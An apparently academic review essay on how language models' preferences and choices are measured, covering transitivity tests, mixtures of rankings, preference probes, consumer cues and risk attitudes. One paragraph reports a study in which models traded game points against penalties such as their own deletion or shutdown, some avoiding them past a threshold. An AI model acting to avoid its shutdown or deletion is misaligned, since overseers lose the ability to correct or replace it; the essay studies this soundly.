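The usual approach with language models is to assume a single scale and see how well it fits. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model's choice depends on independent, normally distributed draws:

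P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. This is a form of the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then chose new pairs whose fitted averages were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They repeated the fitting and selection several times. They also asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option gets a rate of 50% and looks indifferent, although its answers follow a firm rule.

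The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. In the largest ones, less than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, the wording or the option labels. However, cycles are unlikely when the outcomes vary this much, because a model that is inconsistent about small gifts can still reliably prefer all of them to an asteroid impact.

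The model also allows some violations of strong stochastic transitivity (SST), the rule that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, then A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 83% of the time. This violates SST, even though the options have one clear ranking and no cycle.

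*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found much less coherence. Eight models played a game in which choosing the number 3 earned the most points. In five versions, choosing 3 also led to a penalty for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered each question 50 times at every level. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five (10%) met the study's standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 (54%) showed no trade-off.

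These figures don't measure transitivity. A model that takes the points at every level of severity shows no trade-off, but its choices are consistent. The standard for coherence was also strict, because the share of points-maximising choices had to move in one direction at every step. When the penalty was a restriction on GPT-4o's capabilities, that share varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, yet Mikaelson and colleagues classed the trade-off as weak because the change was not steady. With 50 answers per level, sampling error alone can interrupt a steady decline. Some of the coherent cases were simple thresholds. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points up to deletion level 4 and gave them up from level 5.

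### A test for one noisy ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested the single scale more directly on seven models whose weights are public. Two tasks had no correct answer. In one, the models decided which of two jokes was funnier. In the other, taken from an online experiment about self-driving cars called the Moral Machine, they decided which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. In two factual tasks, they decided which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

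To measure violations of SST, Chawla and colleagues first ordered the items by their average rate of winning. For every set of three items i, j and k, in that order, they calculated how far the rate for i over k fell short of the larger of the other two rates. The SST deficit is the average shortfall over the set T of all such triples:

D = (1/|T|) Σ max( max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k), 0 ).

In the joke example, the average winning rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. The formula therefore compares the 70% rates for A over B and B over C with the 40% rate for A over C, which gives a deficit of 0.3.

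Some deficit will appear by chance when the number of answers is limited. To find out how much, the researchers estimated how the choice rate rises with the gap between two items' average win rates, assuming only that this rate never falls as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this relationship. The real deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they analysed each prompt version and presentation order separately.

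The excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical value was 0.0002, so a single ordering was almost right. For OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, it was 0.092. Some choices also formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This test can't rule out all random utility models. Chawla and colleagues say that all such models obey SST, but their definition includes only those in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, and the numerical example above shows that their model can break SST. The average deficit also can't distinguish a cycle from a preference that is weaker than expected. If a model uses the ranking A, B, C in 70% of runs and C, A, B in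 the rest, it always picks A over B, and it picks B over C and A over C 70% of the time. The deficit is again 0.3, but there is no cycle.

Moderate stochastic transitivity would be a better test when some options are noisier than others. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) defines this to mean that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the less frequent of those two results. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model satisfies this rule whatever the variances, so clear violations would count against that model too.

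The labels may also cause violations. Each item appeared with a random letter, and the model answered with a letter. According to the paper's pseudocode, each pair of items received its two letters once and kept them for every repetition. If a model favours K over T, the item labelled K gains an advantage in that pair but not necessarily in others. This bias could produce violations for every prompt version and order, so the researchers' checks would not remove it. They mention that the same analysis could control for letters, but they concentrated on wording and order.

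### How many orderings the answers need

Chawla and colleagues name three explanations for apparent intransitivity in the research on choice: comparison on several dimensions, correlated noise, and the averaging of several consistent orderings. They chose to develop the third. In their model, each answer involves first drawing an ordering k with probability π(k). With probability α(k), the model then picks an option by a fair coin toss. Otherwise, its choice depends on the difference between the items' scores θ in that ordering:

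P(i over j) = Σ π(k) [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(θ(j,k) − θ(i,k))) ].

The coin toss represents cases in which a language model can't or won't decide. The fit allows up to five orderings and favours explanations with fewer. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). This number is 2 when two orderings are equally common and 1.4 when they split 90% to 10%. It is 2.97 for the joke example.

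The table shows this number for six of the models, with the typical excess SST deficit when wording and order are fixed.

| Model | Moral dilemmas: effective orderings | Moral dilemmas: excess deficit | Half-lives: effective orderings | Half-lives: excess deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 | 1.00 | 0.077 |
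| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 | 4.48 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 | 1.99 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 | 4.08 | 0.021 |

The number of orderings doesn't track the size of the violations. For half-lives, OLMo needed only one ordering and DeepSeek needed about four, yet OLMo's excess deficit was almost four times as large. A single ordering with this kind of noise always obeys SST, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain the violations in models that needed only one. It may also contribute to the violations in the other models.

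Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture's predictions by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the missing choice rates. The mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. But they compared it only with single-ordering models. A model with two scores per item, or with correlated noise, might have predicted them equally well, and they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple orderings.

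They also tested whether the method recovers known orderings from artificial data. It was accurate with few orderings but less so with five, especially for the rarer ones. It failed when there were many orderings with similar scores, or when most choices were coin tosses. The paper reports good recovery for up to four orderings, but the main simulations used one, two, three or five, not four. DeepSeek's 4.89 on moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of five, where recovery is least reliable, and the fit for Qwen 2.5 on the same task did not converge properly. All the artificial data came from the mixture model itself, so the simulations don't show how many orderings the method would report for a model that compares attributes one at a time.

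### What the orderings represent

The human answers to the moral dilemmas are a useful comparison because they came from many people, who presumably did have different rankings. The fit divided the answers into three orderings. The most common, at 59%, put children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, at 26%, favoured people of high status who obeyed the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two orderings matched neither.

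The orderings for factual questions are harder to see as points of view. DeepSeek placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined share of 41%, and 41st in its most common one. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular items. The moral orderings might also partly reflect such confusion, but there is no correct ranking to check them against.

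They call the general idea a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it arises because models learn from authors and annotators with incompatible values. They also say that the orderings describe behaviour and imply no internal mechanism.

Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures when they removed sampling error. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first, so the researchers could read the choice probabilities from the first token. Each model judged six groups of acts in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of probabilities per model and 60 in total.

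In 36 of the 60 sets, all the probabilities leaned toward a single ranking. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles. A set can lean toward a single ranking without fitting any mixture. For example, if a model always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time, no mixture fits, because every ranking in it would have to put A above C. The mixture test is pass/fail, so a set that narrowly misses counts the same as one that is far off.

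The results changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, but an average of other patterns can look like one too. Averaging can also create cycles. Suppose that under one prompt a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 90% of the time, and that under another prompt these rates are 20%, 90% and 0%. The first prompt gives the ranking A, B, C and the second gives B, C, A. The average rates are 55%, 75% and 45%, which put A over B, B over C and C over A.

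Some of the fitted orderings may also reflect differences between prompts, because Chawla and colleagues combined answers to different prompt versions and presentation orders before fitting the mixture. The separate analyses show that violations occur within each condition, but they don't show that the model switches rankings within a condition.

### A preference scale inside the network

Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences in the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly asked each model which of two tasks it would carry out, using tasks that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests, and fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks using Mazeika and colleagues' method. They then presented the tasks one at a time, recorded the residual stream just before the model's answer, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. For tasks outside the training set,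 the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics absent from training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

The researchers used the probe's weights as a steering vector, which they call the preference vector. They added it to the activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. In Gemma, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99% as the steering strength increased from −6% to +6% of the activations' typical size. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

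They also measured Gemma's preferences under six prompts that each gave it a different persona, such as a mathematician or a slacker. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default ones, but the probe trained on the default persona still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. Steering with the same vector moved the average choice rate across the six personas from about 5% to 95%.

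However, the vector had almost no effect on Qwen's choices, even though the probe was accurate. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so Gemma can choose without it. Probes also barely transferred between the default version of Qwen and one they had trained to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other.

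### Why both findings can be true

The studies used different models and tasks. The closest match is Gemma 3 12B, a smaller relative of the model that responded to steering. Describing its choices took about two orderings for moral dilemmas but only one for each of the other tasks. Nobody has applied the mixture model to the task choices behind the preference vector.

The probe could not have found a cycle even if the choices contained one. Fitting utilities reduces the choices to one number per task, which removes any cycle, and the probe then predicts one number for each task separately. Such numbers always form a ranking. With a correlation of 0.87, the probe's predictions account for about three-quarters of the variance in the utilities, so other influences may account for the rest. Successful steering also doesn't rule out a network that compares tasks attribute by attribute, because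 such a network could still respond to a large push in one direction.

One direction could also serve several orderings if its readings depend on the context. Write the score of item i in context c as

s(i, c) = w·x(i, c) + b.

The weights w and constant b stay the same, but the activations x change with the persona or the prompt. The scores form a consistent ranking within any one context, but that ranking can differ between contexts, and averaging choices across contexts can create a cycle.

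Gilg and colleagues found such a change in Gemma. Under the default persona, the probe scored responses to harmful requests 4.52 points lower on average than responses to harmless requests on the same topic. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The probe transferred only partly between personas, so the rankings probably also use other directions. This shows several rankings in one network, but the researchers selected each ranking with a prompt, whereas Chawla and colleagues' explanation requires a model to change rankings without a new persona.

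### Where a network could switch rankings

When a person answers the same question twice, attention, mood and activity in the brain may all have changed. A network has no equivalent variation within a forward pass. Given the same weights and prompt, it computes the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences. As Wasson and colleagues point out, an identical prompt returns identical probabilities if nothing is sampled. (A hosted service may add variation of its own, as Jev did in the previous section.)

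If the model answers immediately, the only random step is the software's draw of the answer. A 70% choice rate means that the network computed a probability of 70%, and repeated draws use that same probability, so the network isn't switching rankings between them. It may instead have combined several considerations into a compromise for that pair, which can produce the same choice rates as switching. The mixture model can't distinguish the two because it is fitted only to counts of how often each item beat each other item.

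Sampled reasoning can lead a model to switch between orderings. If it starts by writing about a victim's age, it may reach a different answer than if it starts with whether the victim was crossing legally. This could explain some of the orderings in DeepSeek, which reasons before answering, but not the 4.48 orderings for half-lives in Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers without a reasoning stage.

The remaining sources of variation are in the prompt. Random letters can favour one item in a pair, and a new wording or presentation order can change which considerations matter most. In Wasson and colleagues' study, reversing the order changed either the ranking or how the choices violated one in 26 of 30 cases. These are different inputs that lead to different computations, so the variation looks random only when a researcher combines the answers.

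### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs several choices from the same internal state, which is impossible with people but easy with a network. Suppose a model's overall choices among three jokes, A, B and C, form a cycle. The researcher has the model write 200 short statements of what makes a joke funny before it sees any jokes. After each statement, the researcher asks about each pair of jokes in a separate copy of the conversation and reads the probabilities from the logits. The three answers share a starting point but can't influence one another. Repeating every question with the letters and positions swapped and averaging the results cancels simple biases towards a letter or position.

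| Source of the cycle | Choices after one statement | Choices after different statements |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between rankings | Consistent | Several different rankings |
| Comparing attributes one at a time | A cycle, possibly with a sum above 2 | Mostly the same cycle |
| A compromise between rankings | A weak cycle, with a sum of at most 2 | Mostly the same cycle |
| Letters or positions | No cycle after averaging | No cycle after averaging |

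Writing a statement might itself make the model more consistent than usual, so the researcher should include a version without one. For models that reason, the researcher could add another version that starts with the model's ordinary reasoning about one pair, cut off before it favours an answer, and then asks about all three pairs.

If the rankings do change with the statement, a researcher can use the preference vector to help find out how. They would train a probe on choices made without any statement, then read its score for each joke after each statement. If the scores change order along with the choices, the network uses one direction for several rankings. If the scores stay in the same order, the switch happens elsewhere in the network.

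Activation patching could then test whether the jokes' representations carry the ranking. The researcher would take two statements of equal length that lead to different rankings and copy the activations over the jokes' text from the first statement's run into the second's. If all three choices change to match the first statement, those activations are enough to transfer the whole ranking. If they don't, the researcher could next patch the marker that ends the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues reversed more than half of Gemma's choices by replacing the marker's activations at any one of layers 28 to 34 with those from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Part of that effect remained when both tasks were new, which suggests that the marker partly stores a position in the list. The test should therefore keep the jokes in the same positions in both runs, so that a change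 in choice can't come from copying a position.

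## Testing the steps between a cue and a choice

Most theories of choice describe several steps, but an experiment that records only the final choice tests all of them together. Researchers can instead test a theory's prediction about each step separately. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) does this with a theory of how the setting of a purchase affects what people buy. The language models made the choices the theory predicts for people, but mostly did not match its prediction about an earlier step.

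### A cue, a category and two weights

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Andrei Shleifer and their colleagues propose that people begin a decision by working out what kind it is. They compare the current setting with past ones and pick the closest category. Buying jam in an organic farm shop resembles earlier treats, so they treat it as *hedonic* consumption (for pleasure), while buying jam in a convenience store resembles earlier errands, so they treat it as *functional* consumption (for a practical purpose).

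Let κ measure how hedonic the setting is, from 0 for the convenience store to 1 for the farm shop. The buyer treats the purchase as hedonic if κ is above a threshold, which rises with the ratio of past functional purchases to past hedonic ones. The category then sets two weights, α_Q for quality and α_P for price. The value of option j is

u(j) = α_Q·q(j) − α_P·p(j),

where q is its quality and p its price. A hedonic category raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price.

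Suppose a buyer is choosing between headphones A ($120, rated 8) and B ($60, rated 6), and a functional cue leads to weights of 20 per rating point and 1 per dollar. A's higher rating is then worth 40 and its extra cost counts 60 against it, so B wins by 20. A hedonic cue could make A win by 20 in at least two ways. It could change the weights to 25 and 0.5, as the theory requires, or it could keep the weights the same and add a bonus of 40 to the more expensive product.

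| | A's lead over B | Effect of one more rating point for A | Effect of adding $20 to A's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional cue | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| Hedonic cue, new weights | +20 | +25 | −10 |
| Hedonic cue, fixed bonus | +20 | +20 | −20 |

An experimenter can tell new weights from a bonus by varying A's price and quality, because only new weights change how much those variations matter. The original choice between A and B isn't enough to tell them apart.

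### Five cues and twelve models

Sun and colleagues took five pairs of cues from research on consumers and adapted them to each product.

| Cue | Hedonic version | Functional version |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase trigger | Curious about the product, considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out one without overpaying |
| Retail setting | A specialist shop's page with staff picks | A marketplace page sorted by price |
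| Payment source | A gift card | An ordinary bank account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase, no special reason |
| Reasoning frame | Thinking about the experience of using it | Thinking about how to complete the purchase |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and GPT 5.4 rated the quality of each description from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues paired neighbouring versions and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 800 menus. Each menu appeared once with each of the ten cues and once with a neutral sentence, which made 8,800 questions. They also multiplied the price of the better product by ten factors between one and two, which added 88,000 questions, and varied its description in five small steps, which added 44,000 more, for about 140,000 in total.

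Twelve models answered the 8,800 basic questions. For the ten whose logits were available, Sun and colleagues also estimated how steeply the logit difference between the premium and standard products changed with price and with quality. The theory predicts that a hedonic cue flattens the slope for price and steepens the slope for quality.

### Human choices without human weights

Every model chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, and on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, with the premium share 248% higher after its hedonic version than after its functional version. The payment cue had the smallest, at 36%. Without a cue, the models chose much as they did after a hedonic one, so most of the gap came from functional cues moving them away from the premium product.

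The weights mostly failed to change as predicted. Ten models and five cues make 50 combinations. The hedonic cue both reduced sensitivity to price and increased sensitivity to quality in only 26% of them. Both changes were in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one was in the predicted direction in 62%. If the direction of each change had been an independent coin toss, the expected figures would have been 25%, 25% and 50%. The retail cue produced the human pattern in six of the ten models, and the purchase trigger produced it in none.

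The models chose systematically, all favouring lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44.

In the 62% of combinations with one correct change, sensitivity to price and quality must have risen or fallen together. For example, Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both with the hedonic reasoning frame and less sensitive to both with the hedonic purchase trigger. A change in decisiveness would produce this pattern. If a cue multiplies a model's logits by 1.5, both slopes become 50% steeper, but the model still trades price against quality at the same rate.

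The theory's prediction concerns that rate, α_Q/α_P. If sensitivity to price rises by 10% and sensitivity to quality by 50%, the ratio rises by 36%, as predicted, but Sun and colleagues count this combination as unlike human behaviour. The 26% may therefore understate the agreement with the theory. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of hotel choices, the estimated price coefficients range from −1.17 to −13.25 across three models, and some of that range may reflect differences in decisiveness. Dividing the coefficient for a better view by the price coefficient cancels any common factor and gives a willingness to pay.

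### Evidence for the category step

Sun and colleagues also tested for categorisation in seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They put eight purchases of other products, each with a cue but no answer, before a question without a cue. As the number of hedonic examples rose from zero to eight, the premium share rose from 49% to 74%. Under the theory, the examples act like recent memories and lower the threshold for a hedonic category. But a model could infer from them that this shopper likes nice things, which requires no category. Sun and colleagues suggest that inferences about the user may explain why the most capable models were so sensitive to context.

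Cues should matter less for products that clearly belong to one category. GPT 5.4 rated every product on a scale from purely functional to purely hedonic, and the cues had a larger effect on products in the middle than on dish soap at one end or greeting cards at the other. This is weak evidence for categories, because a fixed change in logits has a smaller effect on choices that are already lopsided. Adding 1 to the logit difference raises a choice rate of 50% to 73%, but raises a rate of 95% only to 98%.

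Another test avoided this problem by measuring the cues' effects in logits. The effects were still smaller when the model had a strong preference under the neutral sentence, which counts against a fixed bonus for the premium product. It is less clear that this result supports the category explanation, because many other processes also give new information more influence when the chooser is uncertain, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

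### More capable models were not less sensitive

The theory assumes that context effects in people come partly from limited attention. If the same is true of AI models, more capable models should show smaller effects. The two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smaller ones, as expected. But Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than Qwen 3 32B.

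Letting the Qwen models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect on choices, and it increased the effect in the 8B and 14B versions. Reasoning produced the human pattern of weights in all four Qwen models for the reasoning-frame cue, which practically instructs the model to think in a hedonic or functional way, but the results for the other cues were inconsistent. Reasoning may therefore help a model follow an explicit instruction to reweight price and quality without making it do so when the cue is indirect.

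### What a failed prediction counts against

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people have different decision mechanisms. This follows only if the theory is right about people and the experiment measures the same thing in models and people. No people answered the questions given to the models, so the evidence that people reweight price and quality comes from separate studies with other products and methods. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their cues may differ from the cues in those studies.

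People might fail the same test. Human studies usually report averages over many people, and the results for individual people and cues could be just as mixed as those for individual models and cues. But averaging didn't make the models' results fit the prediction. With all ten models combined, only the reasoning-frame cue significantly changed both weights in the direction seen in people. With all five cues combined, four of the ten models showed the pattern.

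The cues may also mean different things to people and to models. Some mention price or quality directly, as when the shopper wants to replace a knife "without overpaying". A person might treat this as part of the setting, while a model trained to help users might treat it as a request for the cheaper knife. If the model chose that knife to be helpful, its choice would reveal little about categories in memory.

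The results show that this theory, in the form tested, describes the models poorly, because their choices respond to cues without the consistent reweighting it requires. This is true regardless of how people would answer the same questions, but we would need people's answers to tell whether the models' mechanisms differ from human ones.

### Cautious bids for an infinite gamble

Lotteries allow a similar test with an exact benchmark, because the researcher can calculate their expected payoff. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The nth toss adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ, or $1, to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

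In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for their highest bid to play a coin-toss game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them typically gave finite bids, with a median of $10, which looks like human caution. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ if none landed heads. This made the expected payoff exactly $21, and most models bid exactly that. The researchers classified 26 of the 28 models as answering at the mathematical limit.

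The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, because a longer run of tails would have earned more. Yet a median bid of $10 means that at least 14 models offered $10 or less for the original game, so at least 12 of them must have bid more for the shortened game. A simple explanation could be that the model bids the expected payoff if it is finite, and otherwise gives a modest number that sounds reasonable. The low bid for the original game would then not be due to risk aversion.

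Telling the models to imagine being human changed some answers, but most response patterns stayed in the same category. As with the product cues, no people answered the same prompts. Based on earlier research, Huang and colleagues counted a model as human-like on the shortened game only if it bid less than on the original. But fewer than one game in a million lasts beyond 20 tosses, so a person who ignores remote chances might bid the same on both and also fail the test.

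### Models and people facing the same lotteries

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of lotteries. They varied the order of the options, described the outcomes as gains or as losses, and presented each lottery either as stated probabilities or as a list of past payoffs. They compared all the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff.

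The leading reasoning models chose much like this agent, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for leading conversational models, which don't receive the same training in reasoning. Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human answers was 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

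People were much steadier than the conversational models, which often switched their choices when the order or the wording changed. In this respect people were closer to the reasoning models, so the switching does not look like a human weakness. When the lotteries appeared as lists of past payoffs, the reasoning models' choices correlated more strongly with human ones, probably because people had moved towards maximising expected payoff rather than because the models had become more human.

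Reasoning made models less sensitive to context in these lotteries but not in Sun and colleagues' product choices. This may be because a model can calculate a lottery's expected payoff and ignore everything else, but no calculation shows which of two knives to buy. In the product choices, the cue may be the best available evidence of what the shopper wants, and a model that reasons for longer may make more use of it.

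### Prospect theory as a description of models

Many researchers describe a model's attitude to risk by fitting prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory transforms both payoffs and probabilities:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If σ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. If γ is below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, 2025) estimated these parameters for seven models from 35 pairs of lotteries, with 256 answers per pair. The human figures come from an earlier study in Vietnam.

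| | σ | λ | γ | Average error in choice rate | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
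| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The pseudo-R² is 0 if the theory predicts choices no better than a coin toss, and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. Wang and colleagues required a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10 and an average error of at most 0.20. Two models failed both conditions, including Qwen 2.5 14B, even though its parameters look reasonably human. Qwen 2.5 7B passed with a λ that makes losses almost irrelevant. A low pseudo-R² doesn't necessarily mean the theory fits poorly, because the measure is also low when a model chooses each option about half the time, however well the theory predicts those rates.

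Wang and colleagues then estimated what probability each model attached to expressions such as "highly likely", and replaced the numerical probabilities with these expressions. If the parameters measured a stable attitude to risk, they should have stayed about the same. The estimates of σ were fairly steady for most models, but those of λ and γ changed considerably. Some change is to be expected, because the words matched the numbers only approximately.

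A model can also get an ordinary test score when utility functions fit its choices poorly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six models a standard questionnaire on financial risk, and all six scored as average. They then fitted a wide range of utility functions to each model's choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 60% for a reasoning model built on Llama 8B, where guessing would give about 50%.

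Even a good fit may not identify the parameters. In a choice between two losses, λ and the decisiveness parameter both multiply the difference in value, so a λ of 2 with a decisiveness of 3 predicts the same choices as a λ of 3 with a decisiveness of 2. Ge and colleagues fitted their human data with this standard version of the theory and with one that has separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses. The two versions fitted about equally well, but the estimate of σ was 0.04 in the standard version, which implies extreme risk aversion, and 0.87 in the other, which is close to risk-neutral. In the standard version, people differ from the models in their attitude to risk, whereas in the other they differ mainly by choosing almost at random between losses.

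### Separating evidence from its use

Fitted parameters are more informative when the experiment makes some of the steps visible. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. This separates sampling (choosing which buttons to try) from inference (using the results).

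To measure mistakes in inference, the researchers calculated how often the best possible final answer would have been right given the evidence a player had collected. They measured mistakes in sampling by comparing that figure with the success rate of a near-optimal player that also chose its own evidence. People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best language model. Longer reasoning improved the models' inference a great deal but their sampling only slightly. Success rates alone would not have shown which step produced the improvement.

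The researchers also fitted a model of the hidden steps. It has a running score h for each button, which changes after each result:

h(t) = (1 − β)·h(t − 1) + Δh(t),

where Δh is the evidence from the latest result and β is a memory parameter. With β at 0.2, a result counts for only a third of its original weight after five more rounds. With β at −0.2, it counts for about two and a half times its original weight, so early evidence dominates. A second parameter, κ_f, determines how reliably the player names the button with the highest score. Two others describe a bias towards particular buttons and a tendency to pick blocked ones.

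The best language models had β close to zero and a high κ_f, and longer reasoning moved most models in that direction. Simulations with the fitted parameters reproduced the main features of the behaviour of both people and models. The parameters therefore summarise the behaviour well, but they don't establish that a network keeps a running score. A language model has every earlier result in its prompt and could count them all at the end. If its attention favoured recent results, the fitted parameters would indicate forgetting even though every result was still available to the model.

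Guiomar and colleagues present the hidden variables as hypotheses to test inside the network. Their model predicts a value of h for each button after each round, so a researcher could train probes to detect those values in the activations. If the values are present during the game, patching in a different value should change the final answer. If they appear only when the network has to answer, it is probably counting at the end.

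### Risk and attribute weights inside the network

Some of the internal evidence on risk is negative. People tend to gamble more after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They found a direction at layer 18 that separated prompts about settled outcomes from prompts about open ones, including prompts written later by another model. But steering along that direction barely changed how much Gemma bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered.

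The distinction may still affect Gemma's bets despite this result. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify outcomes as settled or open, similar steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. The vector hardly changed the answers even to a direct question about the concept, so it may have been too weak to reveal an effect on betting. As with the preference vector in Qwen, an accurate probe did not make steering effective.

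*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reported more success with emotions in Qwen 3 4B. When a prompt told the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoff. Adding a vector for fear to its activations instead made it more cautious, but it still gambled more as the expected payoff rose. Fitted risk curves can therefore show whether an intervention changes how a model responds to payoffs or makes the model ignore them.

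The closest evidence on attribute weights comes from models trained to have known preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen 3 32B to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden weights on five product attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences from the same data and followed them closely, but only one could describe its attribute weights accurately.

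To find out where the weights took effect, the researchers gradually switched on the components added in the last stage of training and estimated how much each contributed to the answer. The contribution to choices peaked at layer 38 in the models that described their weights accurately and at layer 49 in the others. A regression on the choices alone would have produced nearly the same weights for both groups, so it would not have shown that the networks applied them at different layers.

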